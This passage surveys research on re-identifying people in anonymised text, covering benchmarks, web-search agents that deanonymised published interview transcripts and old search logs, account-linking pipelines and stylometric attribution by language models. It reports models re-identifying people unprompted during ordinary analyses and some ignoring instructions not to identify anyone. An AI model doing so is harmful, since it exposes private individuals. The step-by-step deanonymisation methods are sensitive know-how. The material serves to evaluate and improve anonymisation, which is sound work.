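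Free text contains many facts that no census table covers. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a method called BRANCH, in which a language model identifies the personal details in a text and which of them depend on each other, then estimates each probability from what it has learned about the population. Suppose the island of Skerrin has 500 of a country's 5 million inhabitants, and one person in 2,500 nationwide is a vet. Treating the two facts as independent gives an expected 0.2 vets on the island. If the model instead estimates the share of vets among people on such an island, say one in 500, the expected number is one.

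A k-anonymity estimate also depends on the starting population. A prompt in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) tells the model to start with the population of any place the post mentions, or with about 500 million native English speakers if it mentions none. A clinic would do better to start with the population of the area it serves, because an attacker may know where the note came from.

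### Testing tools by population risk

RAT-Bench, the benchmark by Krčo and colleagues, combines attribute inference with these statistics. They started from anonymous records of a US Census Bureau survey and picked 100 people with unusual combinations of five details, such as state, birth date and occupation. They invented direct identifiers for each person, such as a name, phone number and credit card number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a doctor's appointment, a chatbot conversation or a work meeting that mentioned the five details and one direct identifier.

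Each person's details appear in three versions. The easy version gives them in standard form. The hard version writes them in unusual ways, for example with a phone number partly in words. The third version has no direct identifiers and only hints at the other details.

After a tool has anonymised the text, GPT-4.1 tries to infer details about the person. If it gets a direct identifier right, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, the software applies the formula by Rocher and colleagues to the correct guesses to calculate the chance of a correct match in the whole US population. The person counts as re-identified if this chance is above 20%, which corresponds to fewer than five people fitting those details.

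The table shows the share of people re-identified for some of the 12 tools.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub, a rule-based tool | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Average of all 12 | 44% | 69% | 28% |

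With standard spelling, most of the remaining risk came from indirect details such as occupation, because the tools usually caught names and numbers. With unusual spelling, recognisers such as Presidio and Scrubadub also missed many direct identifiers. Azure had the lowest risk, partly because it removed a lot of harmless text. Hardly any tool affected the hints much. The score after one recogniser was 37%, higher than the 32% with no anonymisation, so gaps of a few points between tools may be due to chance.

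Longer texts are harder to protect because one missed identifier is enough to re-identify someone. TEM, a tool that replaces words at random with similar ones, left 33% of people re-identifiable when the text contained one direct identifier and 94% when it contained five.

The adversarial loop described earlier, in which an attacker model's guesses guide the rewriting, depended heavily on the list of details it had to protect.

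| List given to the loop | Standard form | Unusual form | Only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the benchmark's 15 kinds of detail | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's default list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With an incomplete list, the loop was no better than a single prompt and cost much more. Extra harmless entries did little damage, so a clinic that is unsure which details matter is better off listing too many than too few. GPT-4.1 both guided the rewriting and ran the final test, so the 2% is not a held-out result.

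Naming the details also made a single prompt more effective. In a trial on 50 people, adding all 15 kinds of detail to Anthropic's prompt lowered the risk from 30% to 14% for standard spelling and from 56% to 42% for unusual spelling. A prompt that asks only for a summary of at most two sentences, without names, left a 4% risk for both spellings. Such a summary may be enough for a clinic that only wants to know what patients ask about, but not for a fracture study.

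Several choices affect how far these percentages apply to real documents:

- **The people.** Krčo and colleagues deliberately picked people who are easy to single out, so the risk for an average patient is lower.
- **The guesses.** Their software discards the attacker's wrong guesses. A real attacker would not know which guesses to discard, and one wrong detail could lead to the wrong person.
- **The population.** The calculation uses the whole United States. A neighbour on Skerrin, who has 500 people to consider, needs far fewer clues.
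- **The facts.** A detail outside the list, such as the date of an accident, adds nothing to the measured risk.

The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating the share of a clinic's patients at risk.

### Other languages and local identifiers

A tool's score in English may not hold in other languages. On easy texts processed by Presidio, Krčo and colleagues re-identified 48% of people in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. When GPT-4.1 processed the texts with Anthropic's prompt, the figures were 24%, 26% and 24%.

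*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a Malaysian version with local identifiers, including identity card, tax and bank account numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts and then tried to re-identify the people in them. After OpenAI's Privacy Filter processed the Malaysian English texts, the attacker re-identified 18% of people with standard spelling and 59% with unusual spelling. In Bahasa Malaysia, the national language, the figures were 42% and 83%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 redacted the texts instead, using either of two prompts, it kept most of the wording, and the attacker re-identified an average of 23–29% of people across the two languages.

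Presidio's average risk was lower in Bahasa Malaysia (40%) than in English (45%), but the tool had evidently removed much of the content from the Bahasa Malaysia texts. The anonymised versions shared little wording with the originals, with a BLEU score of 0.17, where 1 means identical.

The hints were difficult to write. The attacker re-identified only 5% of people from the original Malaysian English texts that hinted at details. Chew and colleagues rewrote 61 of the 100 texts to strengthen the clues, which raised the figure to 35%, close to the 32% for the American texts. Results for hints therefore depend on how many clues the writers include, so a low score may only mean that the texts contained few.

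### The meaning that survives

Someone who already knows a few things about a patient can use them to find the patient's record and then learn the rest. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They split each document into single claims, such as "she has gained 4 kg", and gave the attacker three of them, reworded. A search model retrieved the record that best matched these claims. A language model then checked how much of the original record the attacker could infer from the retrieved one.

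In their example, the attacker knows that a woman goes to a book club, lost her job three months ago and sleeps late. The matching record no longer gives her exact age but still describes her low mood and marijuana use. On Skerrin, the neighbour who knows about the fall and the hip would learn about the osteoporosis in the same way.

The table gives results for medical exam questions that describe invented patients. The last column shows how often a model answered correctly from the processed description.

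| Processing | Right record found | Information still inferable | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 54% | 47% | 62% |

Azure reduced the inferable information by only 11 percentage points. But the 74% includes symptoms and test results, which a medical study needs, and invented patients in exam questions have few names to remove. A tool that hid every patient's identity and kept all the medical facts could therefore score badly. The share of records found is a better measure of identification here, and it is still high. However, the attacker's three claims came from the record itself, and a real attacker may know different things.

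Xin and colleagues also scored privacy by word overlap, as many evaluators do. The untouched descriptions scored 0.71 out of 1 for privacy, and Azure's output scored 0.73. These scores were high because the search by shared words often picked the wrong record, so a change of wording can look like protection.

They also replaced the descriptions with synthetic ones from a model trained with differential privacy. Even with a very weak privacy setting, ε = 1,024, only 10% of the information remained inferable. But the question-answering model was right only 42% of the time, slightly below the 44% it reached with no description.

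*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) separates sensitive facts from wanted ones so that it doesn't count facts worth keeping as leaks. It lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 texts, mostly company and government e-mails. A written policy for each text determines which of its facts are sensitive. After redaction, GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each fact can still be inferred.

When language models masked words, they removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73–85% of the others. Rewriting removed more of both. After one round, GPT-5 mini removed 63.4% of the sensitive facts and kept 57.2% of the others. After two rounds, it removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts, the most thorough result, but kept only 37.6% of the others.

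The judge model searches for a fact it has been given, which is easier than discovering one. An attacker who did not know what to look for would therefore miss some of the remaining leaks. The method is practical for a clinic on a small sample, because staff can list the facts that must be removed and the facts the study needs, and check both.

### Scoring everyone in the text

Most tests protect one person per document, but a clinic note may also mention a daughter, a neighbour or another patient. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* introduces a test called SPIA that scores everyone. An attacker model first lists all the individuals in the anonymised text, then guesses up to 15 kinds of personal information about each. The researchers compare the answers with 7,040 facts about 1,712 people in 675 court judgments and online texts, and calculate two scores:

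> collective protection = 1 − (facts still inferable / all facts), counted over everyone together
>
> individual protection = the average over people of 1 − (facts still inferable / facts about that person)

Suppose a longer Skerrin note contains six facts about Tolley and two about the brother who drove her to the clinic. After anonymisation, the attacker can still infer one fact about her and both about him. Collective protection is 1 − 3/8 = 62.5%. Individual protection is the average of 5/6 for Tolley and 0 for the brother, or 41.7%, which better reflects his lack of any protection.

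On the court judgments, the Longformer detector masked 99.7% of direct identifiers and 92.3% of quasi-identifiers, but collective protection was only 33.0%. Protection for the applicant alone was 38.4%, so the other people in the judgments only partly explain the low score.

Adversarial anonymisation, which concentrates on one person, often protected the other people in a text less well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47.2% of the applicants' information but only 36.2% of everyone's. DeID-GPT, which masks identifiers throughout the text, protected 67.4% of everyone's information with GPT-4.1. In the short online texts, adversarial anonymisation protected the other people slightly better than the writer. An edit that hides something about the writer often hides something about a relative too, as when "Married life with Lisa" becomes "Life with others".

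These scores also give every fact the same weight and include facts about judges, whose names courts often publish. A protection rate of 33% therefore does not mean that an attacker could identify two-thirds of the people. A hospital could adapt the test by leaving out its own doctors, if their names are public, and applying the population calculation to each remaining person. The brother's two facts may be harmless in a city, but on Skerrin "the vet's brother" is enough to identify both him and the vet.

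## How anonymised text fared against models that search the web

The attacks described so far need material that the tester prepares, such as a list of patients, a collection of documents or a set of facts to guess. A web-search agent, which is a language model that searches the web, needs no such material. Researchers have run these agents on interviews and search logs that companies had already published without names, so these tests are closer to a real attack than most earlier ones.

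### The interviews Anthropic published

On 4 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had questioned 125 scientists, 125 creative professionals and 1,000 people in other jobs. It had told the last group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

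The scientists were the easiest to identify. The interviewer asked them to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. An unusual method applied to an unusual problem can identify a scientist, much as "the only vet" identifies Marian Tolley, and the paper describing the work is usually online.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. Seven transcripts had a match with the highest rating, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

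Finding the publication identifies the speaker if it has a single author, as the dissertations among the six did. A paper with eight authors leaves eight candidates, unless the interview also shows which part of the work the speaker did.

Other teams tried to identify scientists from the same interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also confirmed six matches, but they cannot tell whether these are Li's six, because neither team published names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted them.

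*AgentDoxx* tested its attack on all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, its agent reported a confident match for 124 of them, but 60 of these matches were to Anthropic's published dataset and three were to businesses. The paper then repeated the attack on the interviews matched to a person and kept a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, with high confidence at least twice.

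| Attack | Interviews tried | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | the publication, checked by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | the scientists' interviews | 6 | a person, supported by several clues and outside evidence |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | a person, checked by hand |
| *AgentDoxx* | all 1,250 | 43 | the same person in repeated runs |

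Li's 25% success rate and Lermen's 27% apply only to scientists who described earlier work. Among all 125 scientists, the rates are about 5% and 7%. The 43 matches are 3.4% of all the interviews. The rate was higher among scientists, and only three matches were among creative professionals.

None of the interviewees has confirmed a match, so these counts are estimates. Requiring the same name in several runs removes lucky guesses, but a model can also make the same mistake repeatedly. The rule also excludes people whom the agent found only once or twice. The number of matches may grow even without a better model, because some scientists described projects that they had not yet published. Li rejected only one case with the highest rating. The paper in that case seemed to be still under review, but the agent had found earlier work by an overlapping group of authors.

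Some interviewees had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li reported the attack to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to let it publish their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then made this consent clearer in the dataset's description. The interviews therefore show what light redaction misses, but not how well thorough redaction would have worked.

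### Old search logs, chats and accidental matches

Ko and colleagues also re-examined the search queries that AOL released in 2006. They kept long search histories with clues to a place, and removed those whose users had revealed who they were, for example by searching for their own names. From the rest they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. Their agent named ten people whom the researchers could match to public records. In one case, queries about a specialised profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue together fitted only one person. Identifying a user also links that person to any queries in the history about illness, debt or a family crisis.

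The researchers then masked names, e-mail addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations. The agent correctly named one user and narrowed most of the others only to a broad group. The researchers could confirm the match because that user belonged to their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. Ko and colleagues chose both the search histories and the conversations for their personal clues, so the results of ten in 40 and one in 30 are not rates for ordinary users.

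An agent can also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented tables of ten people, with one person in both, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70–80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0–25%. An instruction to protect privacy lowered the average to 7% for Claude and to zero for GPT-5, but made the analysis slightly worse. A hospital researcher who uses an agent to study the clinic's notes could therefore learn a patient's identity by accident.

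### Linking online accounts

Lermen and colleagues also tested how well language models can find the person behind a pseudonymous account. They could not check guesses about truly anonymous people, so they began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. Given only the cleaned summary, a web-search agent identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

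They then tested the reverse, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the matching account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The attack had four steps:

1. A language model writes a short profile of each account from its posts.
2. A neural search model compares the profiles and keeps the 100 most similar accounts for each person.
3. Language models choose the likeliest of the 100 and check it against the person's details.
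4. The attack reports a match only if the model's confidence is above a threshold.

At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of reported matches were correct, the attack found 45.1% of the accounts. The similarity search alone found 4.4%, and a method adapted from a 2008 attack on film ratings found 0.1%. Adding more candidates protected people only a little. At 90% precision, the share of accounts found fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

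How much people write matters more. In another test, the researchers separated 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a general film forum from their activity in smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only the films each user discussed. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In these tests, everyone the attacker looked for was on the list. A real attacker often doesn't know that, and the matches then become less reliable. Let m be the share of people sought who are on the list. Among these, the attack matches a share t correctly and a share w wrongly. It also reports a false match for a share f of the people who are not on the list. Then

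> precision = m × t / (m × t + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Suppose a model correctly matches 40% of the people who are on its list, matches 2% of them to the wrong person, and wrongly matches 1% of the people who are not on the list. If everyone is on the list, 95% of the reported matches are right. The figure falls to 78% if one person in ten is on it, and to 28% if one in a hundred is.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on only 5,000 test users who were not on the list. To reach that precision, the attack must have reported no false match for any of them at its strictest threshold. A test of that size cannot rule out a false-match rate of six in 10,000, at which only about 1.5% of the reported matches would be right. The success of large-scale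 attacks on people who may not be in the data is therefore less certain than the headline figures suggest.

The tests also favour the attacker because people who linked to their LinkedIn profiles were not trying to hide, and probably wrote more about themselves than careful users would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this inflates the share of people identified.

Finding an account is easier if the attacker already knows a lot about the person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers from publicly searchable online sources. The agents did as well as professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who checked an agent's dossier on themselves rated it highly accurate, and their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile it. In one case, the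 agent worked out a home address from the family's e-mail domain. Someone with the clinic's patient list could now afford such a dossier on every patient, so a tester who gives the attacker only a few web pages about each person may underestimate the risk.

### Interviews whose subjects are known

Because nobody can verify the matches in Anthropic's interviews, the AgentDoxx team created 822 artificial interviews about real people. They started with people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to a page about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview in which the person answered eight questions modelled on Anthropic's. Two other models flagged remaining direct identifiers and factual errors, and human reviewers checked every flagged interview. In a test, 30 readers could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real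 ones (49.3% correct, where guessing gives 50%).

Of the collected facts, 31% were stated openly in the interviews and 22% were hinted at. Nearly half of the facts that appeared were in the first answer, where people describe their job, so a reviewer with little time should start there.

The team tested 15 set-ups of language models as attackers, running some both with and without web search. The search tool excluded the Reddit forum the people came from. The five best set-ups named 47.0–48.3% of the 822 people, and two of these five used models that anyone can download. For the six most reliable attackers, keeping only high-confidence names raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can therefore discard most wrong answers without checking them.

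Three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named 15–28% of the people without any search, apparently because their training data included information about those people. This risk mostly affects people with a public profile, and the 822 include many journalists, filmmakers and company founders. The models' training data probably didn't cover Marian Tolley, but a web search would find the local newspaper's article about her fall.

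The attackers' success also depended on the person's occupation. On average they identified 51% of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, research field and publications together identify one person, whereas dozens of actors have the same film among their credits.

### What masking and rewriting achieved

The team then changed 143 of the interviews in several ways and reran 12 of the attackers. The table gives the share of people the attackers identified.

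| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average of 12 attackers | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names, places and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase of the phrases that a trained model marks | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Removal of the phrases that a trained model marks | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
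| False values for the person's known details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The team reports that at least one of the 12 attackers still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after entity masking. Kimi K3 alone reached the same figure, which would mean that the other 11 found nobody it missed. That is unlikely, so the true combined figure may be higher.

These percentages do not apply to interviews in general, because the team drew the 143 only from the 506, out of 822, that at least one attacker had already solved. The sample also has a larger share of easy cases than the 506. Kimi K3 identified 97% of the people in the sample, but no attacker identified more than 48% of all 822, which is 78% of the 506. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the figures themselves, since every method had the same interviews and the same attackers.

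The trained model in the table learned from the attacks. A larger language model read each training interview together with the attackers' search queries, the results, and their reasoning where it was visible. It marked the phrases that had led to the person, usually combinations of details. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run locally, to mark such phrases from the interview alone, and tested it on the 143 interviews it had not seen. Before training, the small model marked 8.2% of the text, and only a fifth of that matched the larger model's choices. After training, it marked 2.7%, and 77% of that matched, but it still missed about half of the phrases the larger model had marked.

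Removing the marked phrases protected people much better than entity masking, but it also removed six times as much text. The team did not test removing the same amount of text in another way, so part of the improvement may come from hiding more. They also did not measure how useful the interviews remained.

Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well and took less editing, but the software had to be given a list of the person's true details, and it missed some passages that contained them. Several of the reasoning models detected that the false values contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. The method blocked all 12 attackers on only 44 of the 143 interviews.

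The team also told the attacking models not to identify anyone, which lowered their average success to 21.6%. Such an instruction does not protect a published text, because the attacker decides what to tell the model. Three of the weaker models identified nearly as many people with the instruction as without it, or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, but its search results contained the right name for 62% of the interviews. Anyone who can read a model's search history could find the name there.

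### Why masking names does not stop a search

Suppose a recogniser has masked the Skerrin note, which now describes "[name], 52, the only vet on the island of [place]", who broke her left hip in her kitchen on "[date]". An agent can search the web for islands with a single vet. If there are 60, about 30 of the vets may be women, and one or two of those may be 52. A notice that one practice closed for some weeks after its vet had a fall would then identify her. The agent used her job, sex, age and injury, none of which the recogniser masked.

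In the AgentDoxx interviews, the revealing details were often a job, a project and a period of time, so Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Paraphrasing helps somewhat, but it keeps the facts, and a search engine can find a page that describes them in other words.

The attackers struggled mainly to find the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the attackers identified them 91% of the time, but the best attacker retrieved the name for only 53% of the 822 people. An anonymised text is therefore safer when the facts left in it no longer lead a search to a page about the person. When the right name was in the results but the model did not choose it, the model named another specific person 82% of the time, so a partly successful defence can cause trouble for a stranger.

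Masking names leaves the speaker's own phrasing intact. A scientist described their research philosophy in one of Anthropic's interviews, and Ko and colleagues' agent found it in nearly the same words on a public profile.

### Using a search attack to decide what to rewrite

AURA, the system in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, comes from the same laboratory as AgentDoxx. It uses a web-search agent once, before any editing, to find out which details are dangerous in a particular text. It works in four steps:

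1. An agent tries to identify the speaker from the original transcript. A language model turns the clues that it used into broader categories, such as research area, software or career stage, and adds them to the eight usual attributes, such as age and occupation. Another model call lists the content that a researcher would want to keep.
2. The adversarial loop of Staab and colleagues rewrites the transcript for up to five rounds, with the longer list of attributes to hide. AURA compares the result with the original and masks every passage that the loop changed.
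3. A language model writes four sets of replacements for the masked passages. The rest of the transcript stays exactly as it was.
4. Language models score the four versions, and the software chooses one.

The three scores measure how many of five kinds of detail, such as occupation and region, are still too specific, how much of the speaker's personal information a model can still infer, and how much useful content has been lost. The software first discards versions in which more than two kinds of detail are too specific. From the rest, it picks the version that reveals the least personal information, and considers lost content only to break a tie. The scores below are invented.

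| Version | Details too specific | Information revealed | Useful content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 17 | 8 |

Version C reveals the least overall but is ruled out because it has too many specific details. A and B tie, so the software chooses B, which lost less content. A drawback of this rule is that a version scoring 13 for information revealed and 30 for lost content would beat B.

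Running the search agent only once saves a lot of computation, but the agent has to read the original text. For the Skerrin note, it might query a search engine about a vet with a broken hip. That would disclose part of the note to the search engine, even if the clinic ran every language model on its own computers.

### Results on 53 interviews

The AURA team tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and kept the 53 for which they found convincing evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They anonymised these interviews with each method, then used three models that could search the web to try to identify the people again. The table gives the number of people identified out of 53.

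The last column shows usefulness as the share of combinations that survive anonymisation. Each combination pairs a fact about the speaker, such as an occupation, with something the speaker said about using AI, and it survives only if both parts do. For example, a transcript that keeps four of five facts and nine of ten statements keeps 36 of 50 combinations, or 72%.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Combinations kept |
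|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial loop (Staab and colleagues) | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight usual attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, added categories, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, added categories, Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| AURA, added categories, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
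| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

Presidio left between half and three-quarters of these people identifiable. The detailed prompt, an instruction to remove identifying details and keep everything else, protected people little better than Presidio. The short prompt protected them better because the model removed more.

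Most of AURA's protection comes from the categories added by the search agent. With only the eight usual attributes and the same language model, AURA left an average of 10.7 people identifiable, compared with 11 for the adversarial loop. With the added categories, no attacker identified more than seven people. Rewriting only the masked passages mainly helped preserve content. With the eight attributes, AURA kept 72.7% of the combinations and the loop kept 66.3%, though the uncertainty range for that difference runs from almost nothing to 12.7 points.

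The counts are also uncertain because there were only 53 interviews. Seven out of 53 is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 25%. The loop's 12 out of 53 is 23%, with an interval of 12% to 36%, so the two intervals overlap. Even zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of almost 7%. But the advantage appears with all three attackers, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Human readers compared 122 passages rewritten by AURA with the originals and found false information in 13%. They found it in 19% of passages from the adversarial loop and 50% of those from the short prompt, but they read only 16 passages from each. A hospital should check rewritten notes for new errors before using them in a study.

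DP-MLM, which replaces each word at random under differential privacy, stopped every attack at ε = 10 per word but also destroyed the text. One scientist's description of research on care for older people became a string of unrelated words that included "compassion anderson hz". This fits the earlier calculation that the best replacement has at most a 0.3% chance of being chosen at this setting. The formal guarantee cannot explain why the attacks failed, because the total ε would be around 8,000 for a text of 800 words, about the length of the answers in the artificial interviews.

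At ε = 30, DP-MLM still protected nearly everyone but kept only 14% of the combinations. At ε = 100 and above, it protected fewer people and kept fewer combinations than AURA with the added categories. At ε = 100, for example, GPT-5.4-mini identified 13 people, and the transcripts kept 55% of the combinations. With AURA using Qwen3.5-35B, it identified seven people, and the transcripts kept 76%. At these higher ε settings, DP-MLM's text is still awkward to read, but the subject of the interview is clear enough for a search.

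### What the choice of interviews and attackers hides

AURA tested 53 interviews, 4.2% of the published set, chosen because an attack had already worked on them. The 143 interviews in AgentDoxx were chosen the same way. Presidio's masking failed to protect 40 of AURA's 53 speakers from this attacker. That is at least 40 of all 1,250 speakers, or about 3%, so the result does not show that three-quarters of masked interviews are identifiable. It is unknown how many of the other 1,197 speakers a stronger attacker could identify.

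Choosing only successful attacks also makes every method look slightly better than it is, because agents give different answers from one run to the next. When the AURA team repeated attacks on 17 rewritten interviews on the same day, the outcome changed for none, one or two of them, depending on the attacker. Some people would therefore have escaped a second attack even if nobody had edited their interviews. The AURA comparison has no results for unedited interviews, so it cannot separate this effect from the protection the methods gave.

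AURA also gave some protection against held-out attackers. For the two Qwen versions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched for the dangerous details and none of the three final attackers was involved, so the protection did not come only from misleading one model. But DeepSeek had the same instructions as the final attackers and searched the same public web, so it probably found many of the clues they would have used. An attacker with a staff directory, a subscription database or knowledge of the island could use clues that none of these models looked for.

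The small model in AgentDoxx has had an easier test. The 143 interviews were new to it, but its training material drew on searches by the same 12 attackers. The team recommends testing it against attackers it has not learned from, and on other groups of people, before relying on it.

The choice of attacker can change the result considerably. After Presidio, GPT-5.1 identified 26 people and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40, so a test using only GPT-5.1 would have missed at least 14 people at risk. No attacker was best on every kind of text. GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well as the others on all the texts without added noise, but GPT-5.1 identified more people in the DP-MLM texts at ε = 30, 50 and 70. Running several attackers and counting a person as identified if any of them succeeds gives a safer estimate. That estimate still covers only the models and web pages available that day, and the scientists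 in Anthropic's interviews will keep publishing papers that could make them easier to identify.

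## Identifying writers by their style

The attacks discussed so far rely on facts about the person a text describes. A writer's style can also reveal who they are, even when the text contains no such facts. In the Skerrin note, for example, the doctor's habits of phrasing remain after redaction. This matters most to people who write anonymous peer reviews, complaints, staff survey responses or forum posts.

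Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text. One established method, Burrows' Delta, measures how often a text uses common words such as "and", along with features such as semicolons and sentence length. It turns each measurement into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average across all the texts. The distance between two writers is the average difference between their z-scores. Suppose the clinic has two doctors and some older notes by each, with these invented z-scores.

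| Feature | Unsigned note | Dr A's notes | Dr B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "and" | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semicolons | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sentence length | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Average difference from the note | | 0.20 | 1.13 |

Dr A is the more likely author. A real test would need many more features, samples of each candidate's writing, and a longer text, since 29 words are little evidence of how anyone uses semicolons. Large language models may not need the samples, because their training data already include a lot of public writing by many people.

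### One text and no other help

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a single text and asked them to name its author, with evidence and a confidence score. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples.

The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published these reviews or linked them to names, so the models cannot have memorised who wrote them. One researcher, who had helped to organise the conference, ran this test alone. The other texts in the table appeared online after each model's training data cutoff.

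| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Journal reviews with known authors | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Reddit comments by very active users | 68.9% | 36.0% | 19.4% | 13.3% | not given |

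Anthropic's Fable 5.2 identified almost twice as many Reddit users as its Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. The 69% comes from 165 comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year. All the Reddit comments had at least 200 words, and longer texts were generally easier to attribute, so a typical short comment should be harder to attribute.

An attacker can also tell which answers to trust by looking at the model's confidence and at whether it gives the same answer when asked again. On the texts published online, Fable gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. In five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable gave the same answer every time for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct.

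The attack is more accurate when the model has a list of candidates. ICML publishes its reviewers' names without saying who reviewed what. When Desai and colleagues added the 3,672 names to the prompt, Fable's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found.

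### Whose writing the models recognise

These results mainly apply to people who have published a lot. Fable correctly attributed 2% of comments by Reddit users with no other recent activity in the forum and 13% of comments by users with up to 50 posts. It correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there.

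AI companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Desai and colleagues instead gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. On Reddit, the rating predicted Opus's success better than the user's activity did. When one account that Opus identified is compared with one that it did not, the identified account has the higher rating 89% of the time and more posts 78% of the time.

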